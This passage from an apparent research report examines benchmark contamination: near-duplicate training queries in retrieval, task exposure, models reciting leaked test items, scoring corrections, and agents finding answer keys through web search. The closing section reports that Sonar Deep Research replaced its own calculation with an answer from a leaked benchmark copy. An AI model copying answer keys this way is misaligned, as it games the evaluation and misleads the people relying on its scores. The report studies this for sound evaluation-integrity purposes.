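Even small changes in score can reorder systems. Without leakage, KNRM scored below Duet on Robust04 (0.194 against 0.201), but leakage raised KNRM's score to 0.214. On Common Core 2017, monoBERT with leakage overtook PACRR by 0.001, which means little by itself, but researchers often publish rankings based on margins not much larger. On Common Core 2018, PACRR with leakage beat monoT5 without it on the average rank of the first relevant document (1.38 against 1.58), though monoT5 kept its lead in nDCG@10.

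The effect also depended on the size of the training set. With very little data, monoT5 was too weak to benefit from the near-duplicates. Its scores peaked at 8,000 or 16,000 training queries, where leakage helped on the affected topics, but the advantage faded as more queries were added. Near-duplicates made up 0.8% of the queries in the largest Robust04 training set, whereas the 3,960 queries above the cut-off for Robust04 make up about 0.04% of the full MS MARCO and ORCAS data.

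The rerankers showed little sign of having memorised particular documents. When monoT5 had trained on a relevant document for a near-duplicate of a Robust04 topic, it ranked that document at 20.13 on average, compared with 20.15 without that training. The gap in rank between the relevant and non-relevant training documents grew for every reranker on every benchmark, but usually by less than one rank for leakage from MS MARCO and ORCAS.

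Fröbe and colleagues called the overall results "reassuring" but still advised researchers to avoid such leakage. In their experiment, 69% of the Robust04 topics had near-duplicates, yet the average score went down, so a high rate of overlap does not by itself mean inflated scores. This finding may not apply to dense retrievers, because all five models were rerankers and could only reorder what BM25 had found.

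### Interpolation and extrapolation

Dense retrievers depend more on test queries being similar to those in training. In *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models*, Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2022) defined interpolation as testing on queries that have at least one similar or duplicate training query, and extrapolation as testing on queries that have none. They applied the distinction to MS MARCO and to the TREC Deep Learning tracks, which use MS MARCO's training queries and passages but add small, carefully judged test sets.

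Three annotators compared the intent behind each test query with the intent behind ten training queries retrieved with BM25 and ten retrieved with an embedding model.

| Test set | Duplicate intent | Similar intent | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 Deep Learning (43 queries) | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| TREC 2020 Deep Learning (54 queries) | 37% | 22% | 41% |
| MS MARCO development split (sample of 100) | 34% | 19% | 47% |

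The first two columns for 2019 add up to the often quoted figure of 79%. Only 51% had a duplicate. One duplicate pair, from the 2020 set, is "do google docs auto save" and "does google docs automatically save". Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54. The shares may be too low, since the annotators checked only the 20 retrieved queries.

Zhan and colleagues then measured how much models depend on such similar queries. For the small TREC test sets, they compared two training sets of the same size, one containing the queries most similar to the test queries and one excluding them. The large MS MARCO development split covers so many subjects that excluding similar queries would leave few to train on, so they grouped all the queries into five clusters by similarity. They trained on four clusters at a time and tested separately on those four and on the fifth, until every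 cluster had been left out once.

Both methods score the same test queries under both conditions, so the queries can't be easier in one condition than in the other. In the comparisons of repeated and new questions in Natural Questions, the repeated ones may have been easier. BM25, which hardly learns from training queries, scored almost the same in both conditions.

| Model | TREC nDCG@10, interpolation | TREC nDCG@10, extrapolation | MS MARCO MRR@10, interpolation | MS MARCO MRR@10, extrapolation |
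|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.189 | 0.188 |
| BERT reranker | 0.679 | 0.645 | 0.369 | 0.346 |
| ColBERT | 0.597 | 0.585 | 0.358 | 0.324 |
| SPLADE | 0.596 | 0.488 | 0.324 | 0.282 |
| Dense retriever | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.313 | 0.277 |

ColBERT keeps a vector for each word and compares the query with the passage word by word, while SPLADE represents a text as a weighted list of vocabulary words. The TREC columns show results for models trained on 14,000 queries. Without training queries similar to the test queries, the dense retriever lost 14% of its TREC score and the reranker lost 5%. With 200,000 training queries, the losses were 11% and 1%.

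Including training queries similar to the test queries changed which model scored higher. On TREC, the dense retriever beat ColBERT by 0.020 with similar training queries and lost to it by 0.056 without them. On MS MARCO, the dense retriever found 84.8% of the relevant passages in its top 100 with similar training queries, while BM25 with a reranker found 82.4%. Without them, the figures were 78.9% and 81.5%.

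These losses are probably larger than the effect of near-duplicates alone, because Zhan and colleagues removed whole neighbourhoods of related queries. The extrapolating models' training data therefore lacked related subjects as well as repeated questions. The results are still compatible with those of Fröbe and colleagues, since the rerankers in both studies were fairly robust. Repeating the Robust04 experiment with dense retrievers could show whether a small number of near-duplicates is enough to affect their results.

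Training with harder wrong passages and a stronger teacher model barely narrowed the dense retriever's gap. But with 45,000 training queries, starting from a model pre-trained on MS MARCO's own passages cut the loss on TREC from 14% to 6%. This pre-training exposes a model to the benchmark's text collection, as Spider's training did.

Zhan and colleagues also checked whether extrapolation scores predict zero-shot results. They trained 48 dense retrievers, half on similar and half on dissimilar queries, and compared their TREC scores with their scores on 14 BEIR datasets. The rank correlation with TREC-COVID was 0.54 for the interpolation scores and 0.84 for the extrapolation scores, and with Natural Questions it was 0.79 and 0.94. The extrapolation scores correlated above 0.7 with nine datasets, but negatively with FEVER, Climate-FEVER and Touché-2020. The task in those three is to retrieve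 evidence or arguments rather than answers to a search, so a benchmark of search queries may not predict results on them.

### Resemblance without copies

Training queries can resemble test queries in subject or style without repeating any of them. Ren and colleagues varied the training queries and the training passages separately and tested the resulting retrievers on six other BEIR datasets. The scores are average MRR@10 on a scale of 0 to 100.

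| Training queries | Training passages | Average |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | MS MARCO | 37.4 |
| Natural Questions | MS MARCO | 29.2 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 33.1 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia and MS MARCO | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | Wikipedia | 31.2 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 23.3 |

Changing the queries while keeping the passages fixed shifted the average by about eight points. Changing the passages had a smaller effect, part of which may come from poor labels. To pair Natural Questions with MS MARCO passages, Ren and colleagues counted a passage as relevant if it contained the short answer, which can happen by chance.

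The number of queries does not explain MS MARCO's advantage. In a separate experiment, a retriever trained on about 50,000 MS MARCO queries averaged 37.2, compared with 29.2 for one trained on the same number from Natural Questions.

Shared vocabulary between training and test queries may explain some of the differences in zero-shot scores. For each pair of datasets, Ren and colleagues measured the overlap between the 10,000 most frequent words in the queries. On FiQA, the financial dataset, scores rose with overlap across all five training sources, from 11.4 with HotpotQA (6.6% overlap) to 33.5 with MS MARCO (14.0% overlap). On ArguAna, however, MS MARCO had the lowest overlap and still produced the best retriever. With only five training sources per test, the pattern is suggestive at most. The breadth of the training queries could also explain it, since a broad set will share words with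 many tests and teach a retriever more.

FEVER and Climate-FEVER share a more specific resemblance, since both ask for Wikipedia evidence about a claim. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) warns that this similarity complicates Climate-FEVER results for models trained on FEVER. LightOn's *DenseOn with the LateOn* reports scores before and after fine-tuning that show how large the effect could be. LightOn fine-tuned on seven datasets, including FEVER but not Climate-FEVER or SciFact, which tests scientific claims against research abstracts.

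| DenseOn, nDCG@10 × 100 | Before fine-tuning | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 70.7 | 90.7 | +20.0 |
| Climate-FEVER | 18.2 | 37.5 | +19.3 |
| SciFact | 76.4 | 76.0 | −0.4 |

Scores rose almost as much on Climate-FEVER as on FEVER but did not rise on SciFact, so the retriever did not simply become better at handling claims. E5's FEVER score had fallen after fine-tuning on a mix without FEVER, which also points to the FEVER data as the cause. A firm conclusion would require repeating the same training run without FEVER. LightOn says it built a proprietary mix from its findings, so the exact data behind the released model may differ from the public list. Under the rule that excludes only the test dataset from training, DenseOn's Climate-FEVER score would still count as zero-shot.

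### Overfitting to public retrieval benchmarks

Many current embedding models were trained on data that matches public benchmarks more directly. According to *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short*, Snowflake trained its Arctic model on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER, and Alibaba trained GTE on duplicate questions from StackExchange, which one BEIR dataset tests. The paper could not determine all the training data for BGE, the family that includes R1-Searcher's original retriever. *Teaching Dense Retrieval Models to Specialize with Listwise Distillation* (2025) says that pre-training on scientific titles and abstracts may inflate scores on SCIDOCS, another BEIR dataset. *LightRetriever* (2025) found copies of test queries from BEIR and a Chinese benchmark in common retrieval training sets, and removed them.

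Training data also overlaps with newer benchmarks such as BRIGHT, which tests searches that require reasoning to find the right document. The reranker ReasonRank has its own training set for such searches. *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) found that 276 of the 148,107 documents in that set were also correct answers in BRIGHT, and excluded ReasonRank from its main comparison. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) removed 133 of the 6,721 training records (about 2%) as possible overlaps with BRIGHT, and warned that others with the same meaning might remain.

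A model trained on such data can be said to have overfitted only if its advantage shrinks on material it has not trained on. LightOn removed the BEIR items that overlapped with its own training data or with its reconstruction of GTE's, then ranked the models again. GTE-ModernBERT fell from eighth place to last. In a later post, *mDenseOn with the mLateOn*, LightOn reported that nearly every dense model fell in the ranking, while every ColBERT-type model held its place or rose, one of them by six places.

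That pattern matches what Zhan and colleagues found about dense retrievers and unfamiliar queries. The ranks are easier to interpret than the scores, because removing items also changes how hard each test is. But exposure does not seem to fully explain the pattern, since LightOn's own dense model was trained on a data mix derived from GTE's and still ranked high. LightOn also had an interest in the outcome, as its ColBERT-type model came first in both rankings.

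The filter also missed some overlap. It checked for exact copies and shared 13-word sequences, but the test questions in Natural Questions average about nine words. A reworded question of that length would pass, and LightOn had fine-tuned on the Natural Questions training split, which contains many reworded test questions.

Other researchers alter the test instead of filtering it. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) compares scores on public datasets with scores on harder versions of them. On Banking77, a task of sorting customers' banking questions by intent, four embedding models scored between 90.9% and 92.4% on the original and between 79.6% and 87.6% on the harder version. The model with the lowest original score came second on the harder version. On a task of grouping newsgroup posts, one model lost 3.6 points and another lost 14.4. Added difficulty should lower every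 score, but it does not explain why some models lose so much more than others. Overfitting or a general sensitivity to changes in the text might explain the difference. Because these tasks are classification and clustering, the results are only indirect evidence about retrieval.

Private test sets offer a more direct check. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) announced a retrieval benchmark with both open datasets and private ones that only the maintainers of MTEB can run, and reported that some models scored notably lower on the private sets. Hugging Face attributes this to overfitting. But 7 of the 13 private datasets in its announcement are in German, French or Japanese, while only 4 of the 20 open ones include languages other than English. A model trained mainly on English could therefore do worse on the private sets without having overfitted. One commenter on the announcement noticed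 that English-only models tended to drop and multilingual ones did not.

Some of the private sets also derive from public data. One comes from TAT-QA, a set of financial questions, and another includes FiQA, which is in both BEIR and LightOn's fine-tuning mix. A model could have trained on the original questions without access to the private versions.

Private sets guard against a kind of overfitting that involves no shared data. In *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, stephantul points out that developers can keep adjusting a model until its score on an open benchmark rises, without training on the benchmark. A model developed this way could have a perfect zero-shot score on MTEB and still do worse on new queries. RTEB's check on this is currently incomplete because, by November 2026, MTEB had temporarily removed the column of private scores from its *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard and changed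 its code to rank models on the public tasks alone.

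## What the language model itself has already seen

A language model may have been trained on questions similar to those in a benchmark, which this report calls task exposure, or on the test questions themselves, which it calls test-item leakage. Task exposure can teach a model how to answer a certain kind of question, while leakage can teach it the answers. Developers of most recent models do not publish their training data, so researchers usually have to infer whether either occurred from how a model behaves.

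### Practice on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models, which are language models that have been through pre-training but not fine-tuning. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Models trained after November 2023 did better than older ones that had used the same amount of computation. To measure the difference, the researchers fitted this equation:

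A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used in pre-training, r is the score from guessing, and cₑ is the point where models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computation, which was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Around that time, some developers had begun to include instructions and question-answer pairs in pre-training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call any such use of knowledge about the tests "training on the test task", and consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. They fine-tuned every model on the same data before each test rather than trying to exclude such training. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage of newer models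 then fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

Leaked test questions could also have favoured the newer models, so the researchers ran a check that changed only the question format. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the options are not listed and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no advantage in this format, but they led by more than 11 points when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does.

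| Benchmark and format | Advantage of newer models | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Memorised answers should help in both formats, so practice with multiple choice is the better explanation. It may not be the only one, because a model might recall an item more easily in the format it was trained on. The adjustment also worked less well on some harder tests. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the gap shrank only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. The practice questions mostly had four options, and when the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

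Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. Newer models led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, and the lead disappeared after equal practice. Part of an instruction-tuned model's lead over another model can therefore come from practice, even if it is zero-shot in the prompt-only sense and has had no exposure to the benchmark. They did not test Natural Questions or TriviaQA, but practice in giving bare names and dates should raise exact-match scores on those benchmarks too.

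Wei and colleagues held out whole types of task so that FLAN would not practise a type during instruction tuning before being tested on it. Their rule offers little protection once developers include question-answer pairs in the pre-training data. Giving the models the same fine-tuning makes comparisons between them fairer, but they then no longer count as zero-shot under that rule.

### Datasets newer than the training data

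Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, use a stricter standard, counting a test as zero-shot only if the model has seen no examples of the task. They use "task contamination" to mean that a model's pre-training data contains training examples of the task. In this report's terms, task contamination covers both task exposure and training-split exposure.

Li and Flanigan looked for training-data overlap by comparing dates. They tested 12 models, including five from the GPT-3 series, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset came out before the model's data collection ended, so the model could have trained on it. In the other 56, the dataset came out later. They then checwhether each model beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label. Models did so significantly more often on the older datasets.

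Models fine-tuned on each dataset did about equally well on old and new ones, which suggests that the newer datasets were not harder. Between two successive versions in the GPT-3 series, accuracy rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. If instruction tuning had only made the model better at following instructions, accuracy should have risen on both. Li and Flanigan concluded that the tuning had favoured particular older datasets.

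From the newer datasets, they removed every combination of model and dataset in which the model could write an example of the task on request, which they treated as a sign of exposure. A model significantly beat the majority baseline in only one of the 51 remaining combinations.

That result probably understates the models' ability. Many of the 51 combinations involve models without instruction tuning, which follow instructions poorly. The filter could also remove capable models that had no exposure to a task, because a model may be able to write an example by inferring what one looks like from the request. All 12 models date from 2020 to 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

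Dates are also a poor way to enforce the strict definition, because a task can be older than the dataset that tests it. One of the newer datasets tests sentiment classification on political news, but SST-2, a sentiment dataset from 2013, could have been in the training data of every model in the comparison. A direct search of the fine-tuning data of two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, was similarly inconclusive. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of one task, on which it scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA, the model it was built from. But Alpaca gained 24.2 points on a task for which the search found no examples.

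Under Li and Flanigan's definition, a model instruction-tuned on any question answering data is not zero-shot on Natural Questions, even if that data came from other benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would accept such training as long as all the models being compared had the same amount of it.

### Looking for leaked test questions

Researchers have checked training data for test items since the early large language models. In 2020, Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3's training data with its benchmarks by matching n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words). *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that they flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. Such a match can come from a passage the benchmark took from the web, even if the question and answer never appeared in training. According to Li and Flanigan,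 Brown and colleagues held that the overlap had not affected GPT-3's overall performance, although GPT-3 scored higher on the contaminated datasets than on the others.

Without the training data, researchers must rely on indirect signs, which can disagree widely. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied two methods to the same 513 MMLU questions. In a web search, they found similar wording together with the correct answer for 13.8% of the questions. They also hid either a wrong option or a word of the question and asked six models to fill the gap, which flagged 72.5% on average. Models can often guess a missing word from its context, so the second figure is probably much too high. The web search does not show that any model trained on the pages found.

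### Models that recite the test

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for stronger evidence by checking whether base models write out complete test items that appear nowhere in the prompt.

In "benchmaxxing", a developer optimises a model for a benchmark without training on its test items, for example by generating similar questions or tuning the model to the answer format. In "benchleaking", the test items themselves enter the training data. A benchmaxxed model's high scores are not expected to carry over to altered or newly written versions of the test, while a model trained on leaked items may reproduce them word for word.

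The evidence was mixed for models that had been through post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes instruction tuning. Qin and colleagues repeated an experiment that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Such drops are consistent with the models having been optimized for benchmark scores, though the altered tasks may also be harder.

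In another experiment, they looked for signs that a model had learned the rules of hidden tests. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without giving the range of each voice. When they had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. When Kimi K3.1 Pro solved the tasks normally, an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. The model could have guessed some rules, since music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, but guessing does not easily explain the difference between the two models.

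The evidence from base models is much more direct. The continuation test works as follows:

1. The researchers give a base model a few solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary few-shot test.
2. They disable the signals that normally end the output, so the model keeps writing after its answer.
3. They compare everything it writes next with the rest of the benchmark's test set, leaving out the current question and the solved examples.
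4. They count an item as leaked only if the model reproduces the full question, all its options or context, and the reference answer together. Differences in capital letters and spacing do not matter, but a paraphrase or an equivalent answer does not count.

After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote 15 more in the order of the test set, and 14 of them matched completely. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, both ERNIE and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced a problem together with its original misspelling, "examble". Chance is not a plausible explanation for matches like these.

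Qin and colleagues ran the test on 20 benchmarks with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base. The table shows the share of items that leaked for eight of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
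| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 3.3% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.3% | <0.1% | 0.3% | <0.1% |

The WinoGrande figures are poor evidence of leakage. WinoGrande items come in pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence in its prompt can often write the other.

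Qin and colleagues tested only one of this report's six benchmarks, TriviaQA. At most 0.3% of it leaked in any model, so ERNIE's heavy leakage on other datasets does not extend to every public question set. The same may not be true of Natural Questions, which they did not test.

The strict rule keeps false alarms low but misses some items. HumanEval+ contains the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and sometimes different reference solutions. Under the strict rule, 6.1% of HumanEval+ leaked from ERNIE. When the researchers required only a matching problem description, the share was 98.8%, because ERNIE had reproduced nearly every problem but usually not with the solution in HumanEval+.

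### Two readings of the Anti-Hack score

To estimate how much of a score depends on leaked items, Qin and colleagues mark every leaked item wrong without changing the size of the test, and call the result the Anti-Hack score. Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, DeepSeek's score falls from 77.95 to 76.48, Hy3's from 79.86 to 78.55, MiMo's from 80.01 to 75.03, and ERNIE's from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves ERNIE from first place to last.

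On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.21 to 17.21. That looks like the score of a model that can barely do arithmetic, but the method makes a high score impossible. If f is the share of items flagged as leaked and a is the accuracy on the rest, then:

Anti-Hack score = (1 − f) × a

For ERNIE on GSM8K, 1 − f is 19.9%, so even a perfect model with the same flagged items would score only 19.9. Dividing 17.21 by 19.9 gives the accuracy on the unflagged items, which is about 86%. The same division works for other benchmarks:

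| ERNIE's results | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on flagged items | Accuracy on unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.21 | 17.21 | 92% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.60 | 14.20 | 99% | 97% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.15 | 32.81 | 76% | 50% |

The two readings differ because they rest on different assumptions about how ERNIE would have done on the flagged items without the leak. The Anti-Hack score is based on the assumption that it would have got them all wrong. Using the accuracy on unflagged items as an estimate for the whole test means assuming that it would have done as well on the flagged items as on the rest.

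The choice also affects the ranking. Excluding the flagged items from all 20 benchmarks gives ERNIE an average of about 84, still roughly four points ahead of the other models. The reversal Qin and colleagues report therefore depends on giving ERNIE no credit for items it might have solved without having seen them.

Neither number is what the same model would have scored if Baidu had left the test items out of its training data. The Anti-Hack score is almost certainly too low on GSM8K, since a model that solves 86% of the unflagged problems would not fail all the flagged ones. But 86% may be too high, because ERNIE could have trained on unflagged problems without reciting them, and training on about a thousand test problems may have helped it with the rest. The unflagged problems may also differ in difficulty from the flagged ones. For instance, longer problems are harder to reproduce without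 a mistake, so more of them may go unflagged under the strict rule. Only about 260 GSM8K problems are unflagged, so the 86% has a margin of error of about four points either way.

On GPQA-Main, ERNIE's accuracy was 26 points higher on flagged items than on unflagged ones. It scored 50% on the unflagged items, close to the other three models' scores on the whole test (47.5% to 50.9%), so its lead on this benchmark probably comes from leaked items. On GSM8K and OpenBookQA, the gaps were only 6 and 2 points, so leakage may have added little to scores that would have been high anyway.

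### Exposure without recitation

A model may have trained on a test item and still fail to recite it. Qin and colleagues point out that zero matches do not show that the training data contained no test items. Their test is most likely to detect overlap when a model has learned the items in the order of the test file, because one item then leads to the next. If a developer shuffled the items or mixed them with other text, the model might answer each question from memory without reciting the question unprompted.

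In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small language models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as models trained on none, so weak exposure can go unnoticed. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

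However, even one copy of the test set made the correct solutions more predictable to nearly all the models than the researchers estimated any amount of training on the clean text could. A test set can therefore measurably affect a model that can neither solve nor recite it. Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the copies, so a model might also become unable to recite items it once could.

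When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to nearly zero, even after heavy exposure to the originals. The models were too small to solve MATH problems without relying on memorised text. A larger model that can solve many of the problems might lose much less.

Their results also complicate the adjustment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned heavily exposed models on MATH's training split, the test solutions became less predictable because the models partly forgot them. Giving every model the same practice could therefore remove some of the benefit of leaked items as well as differences in task exposure. This has not yet been tested in models of ordinary size.

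### Measuring the effect of exposure

Comparing flagged items with unflagged ones, as in ERNIE's results, mixes the effect of exposure with differences in difficulty. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoided this by deciding which model would train on which items:

1. Singh generated 2,048 small programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each has a unique key and four possible values, only one of which makes the program pass every hidden test. Nothing in the task indicates which value is right, so a model without exposure can only guess.
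2. He split the tasks into two halves and trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a language model. Each adapter learned the right values for one half, with every training record repeated 32 times.
3. He tested every task with both adapters. The task was the same each time, so a difference in accuracy could not come from its difficulty.

He repeated this for Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. He also tested a reworded version of each task and a version with renamed data fields or functions. The last three columns give the gain from exposure in percentage points.

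| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | With exposure | Gain, original task | Gain, reworded | Gain, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Exposure helped in every case, and rewording the task hardly changed the gain, whereas the small MATH models lost their gains after rewording. The difference may come from what the models had to memorise. A MATH solution can run to hundreds of words, and a model that goes wrong early may not recover. Singh's models had to learn only which value belongs to a key, and the key stayed the same in every version.

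Factual questions are closer to Singh's tasks in this respect. The answer is often a single name, and a reworded question usually keeps the most important words, so stable scores after rewording are weak evidence against leakage on a benchmark such as TriviaQA.

The size of the gains does not carry over to other benchmarks, because it depends on how often the records were repeated and how strongly Singh applied the adapters, and because real test questions are not arbitrary key-value pairs. As he notes, the experiment measures the effect of controlled exposure after pre-training, not the average effect of test items that a model happened to encounter on the web. He also trained only one adapter for each half in each setting, so the reported uncertainty leaves out random variation between training runs.

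### Correcting the score question by question

Some researchers try to recover a clean score by changing how an exposed model generates its answers, so that it relies less on memorised text. To check whether this works, they need a clean version of the same model. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, built pairs of clean and exposed models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a mix that included 660 GSM8K training questions to make a clean model, then trained that model further on a mix that included 660 of the 1,319 test questions to make an exposed one.

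Earlier studies judged a correction by the difference between the average scores of the corrected model and a clean model. Hou and colleagues object that errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a clean model might solve one question in 80% of attempts and another in 20%, while the corrected model solves each in 50%. Both average 50%, but the corrected model's solve rate is off by 30 points on each question.

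They therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and compared how often each model answered it correctly. They averaged the absolute differences within groups of questions that the clean model solved about equally often, then across the groups. Without the grouping, a method that made the model fail every question would look good, because the clean model rarely solved most of them. In the table, 0 means the corrected model matches the clean one.

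| Correction method (Llama-2, GSM8K) | Difference between averages | Per-question difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3192 | 0.3261 |
| TED | 0.2813 | 0.3250 |
| Shortcut neuron patching | 0.1812 | 0.2476 |
| LNE-blocking | 0.0235 | 0.2932 |
| RailCap | 0.0728 | 0.1914 |

LNE-blocking estimates how contaminated each question is and suppresses memorised answers accordingly. It seems to restore the clean score almost perfectly when measured by the difference between averages, but it is only slightly better than no correction on individual questions, because it suppresses some answers too much and others too little.

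RailCap is Hou and colleagues' own method. Whenever the output returns to the model's single most likely answer, RailCap lowers the probability of the next word in that answer to that of the runner-up. It had the smallest per-question difference for all three models they tested, though they designed both the method and the measure. Its remaining difference of 0.19 is still far more than sampling noise, since two batches of answers from the same clean model differed by an average of only 0.04 per question.

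## Benchmark answers found through search during the test

A language model that never trained on a benchmark can still find the benchmark's answers during the test. Agents that search the open web can reach copies of test sets, exam-preparation sites and papers that quote test questions. In this report, "search-time leakage" means that a system finds a copy of the benchmark or its answers during the test.

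None of the five senses of "zero-shot" rules out finding answers through search during the test, because they concern training or the examples an evaluator puts in the prompt. An agent may start with no worked examples and then open a dataset page that contains dozens of solved questions, including the one it is working on. Its score would still count as zero-shot, even if it copied the answer.

### Evidence and answer keys

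Natural Questions takes its answers from Wikipedia, so a system is meant to find a Wikipedia page that answers the question, not a web page that lists the benchmark's questions with their answers.

Researchers define leakage differently. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, count a retrieved page as leakage if it gives clues to the answer because it derives from the test set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, count an answer as leaked only if the page contains long verbatim stretches of the question paired with the correct answer. A page older than the benchmark can therefore count as leakage under the second definition but not the first.

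| Page the agent finds | Derives from the test set? | Pairs the question with its answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article that answers a Natural Questions item | No | No |
| Copy of a test set on a hosting site | Yes | Yes |
| Paper's appendix quoting a test question and its answer | Yes | Yes |
| Paper's appendix quoting only the question | Yes | No |
| Trivia site that supplied a TriviaQA question | No | Yes |
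| Reddit thread that supplied an ELI5 question | No | Yes |

One useful test of a zero-shot claim is whether the same kind of page would exist for a new question. Wikipedia covers many questions that nobody has asked yet. The trivia site would not contain a newly written question, so finding an old one there is little evidence of how the system would handle the new one. The Reddit thread is an even clearer case, because ELI5 uses its answer as the reference. DeepMind filtered out forum links when it tested GopherCite.

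PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions based on biomedical papers, is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, a commercial research agent that can search the PubMed database, on 100 of the questions and found leakage in 65% or 78% of them (the paper gives both figures). But the standard version of PubMedQA includes the abstract of the source paper with each question, so an agent that finds the paper itself has arguably done what the task requires, much like one that finds the right Wikipedia page.

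Agents can also leave clues for one another. The blog post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* points out that some commercial websites turn each search query into a permanent public page, so repeated test runs leave traces of the agents' searches on the web. These pages may show what an earlier agent searched for without showing what it found.

### Copies on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity in May and June 2025. The benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of difficult questions written by experts; SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions; and GPQA. They flagged a question if an agent had retrieved a page whose address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

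| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.4% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

The official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face have restricted access, but other users had uploaded open copies. In one case, Sonar Deep Research found an open copy and replaced the result of its own calculation with the listed answer. On HLE, Sonar Deep Research scored over 20 points higher on flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher.

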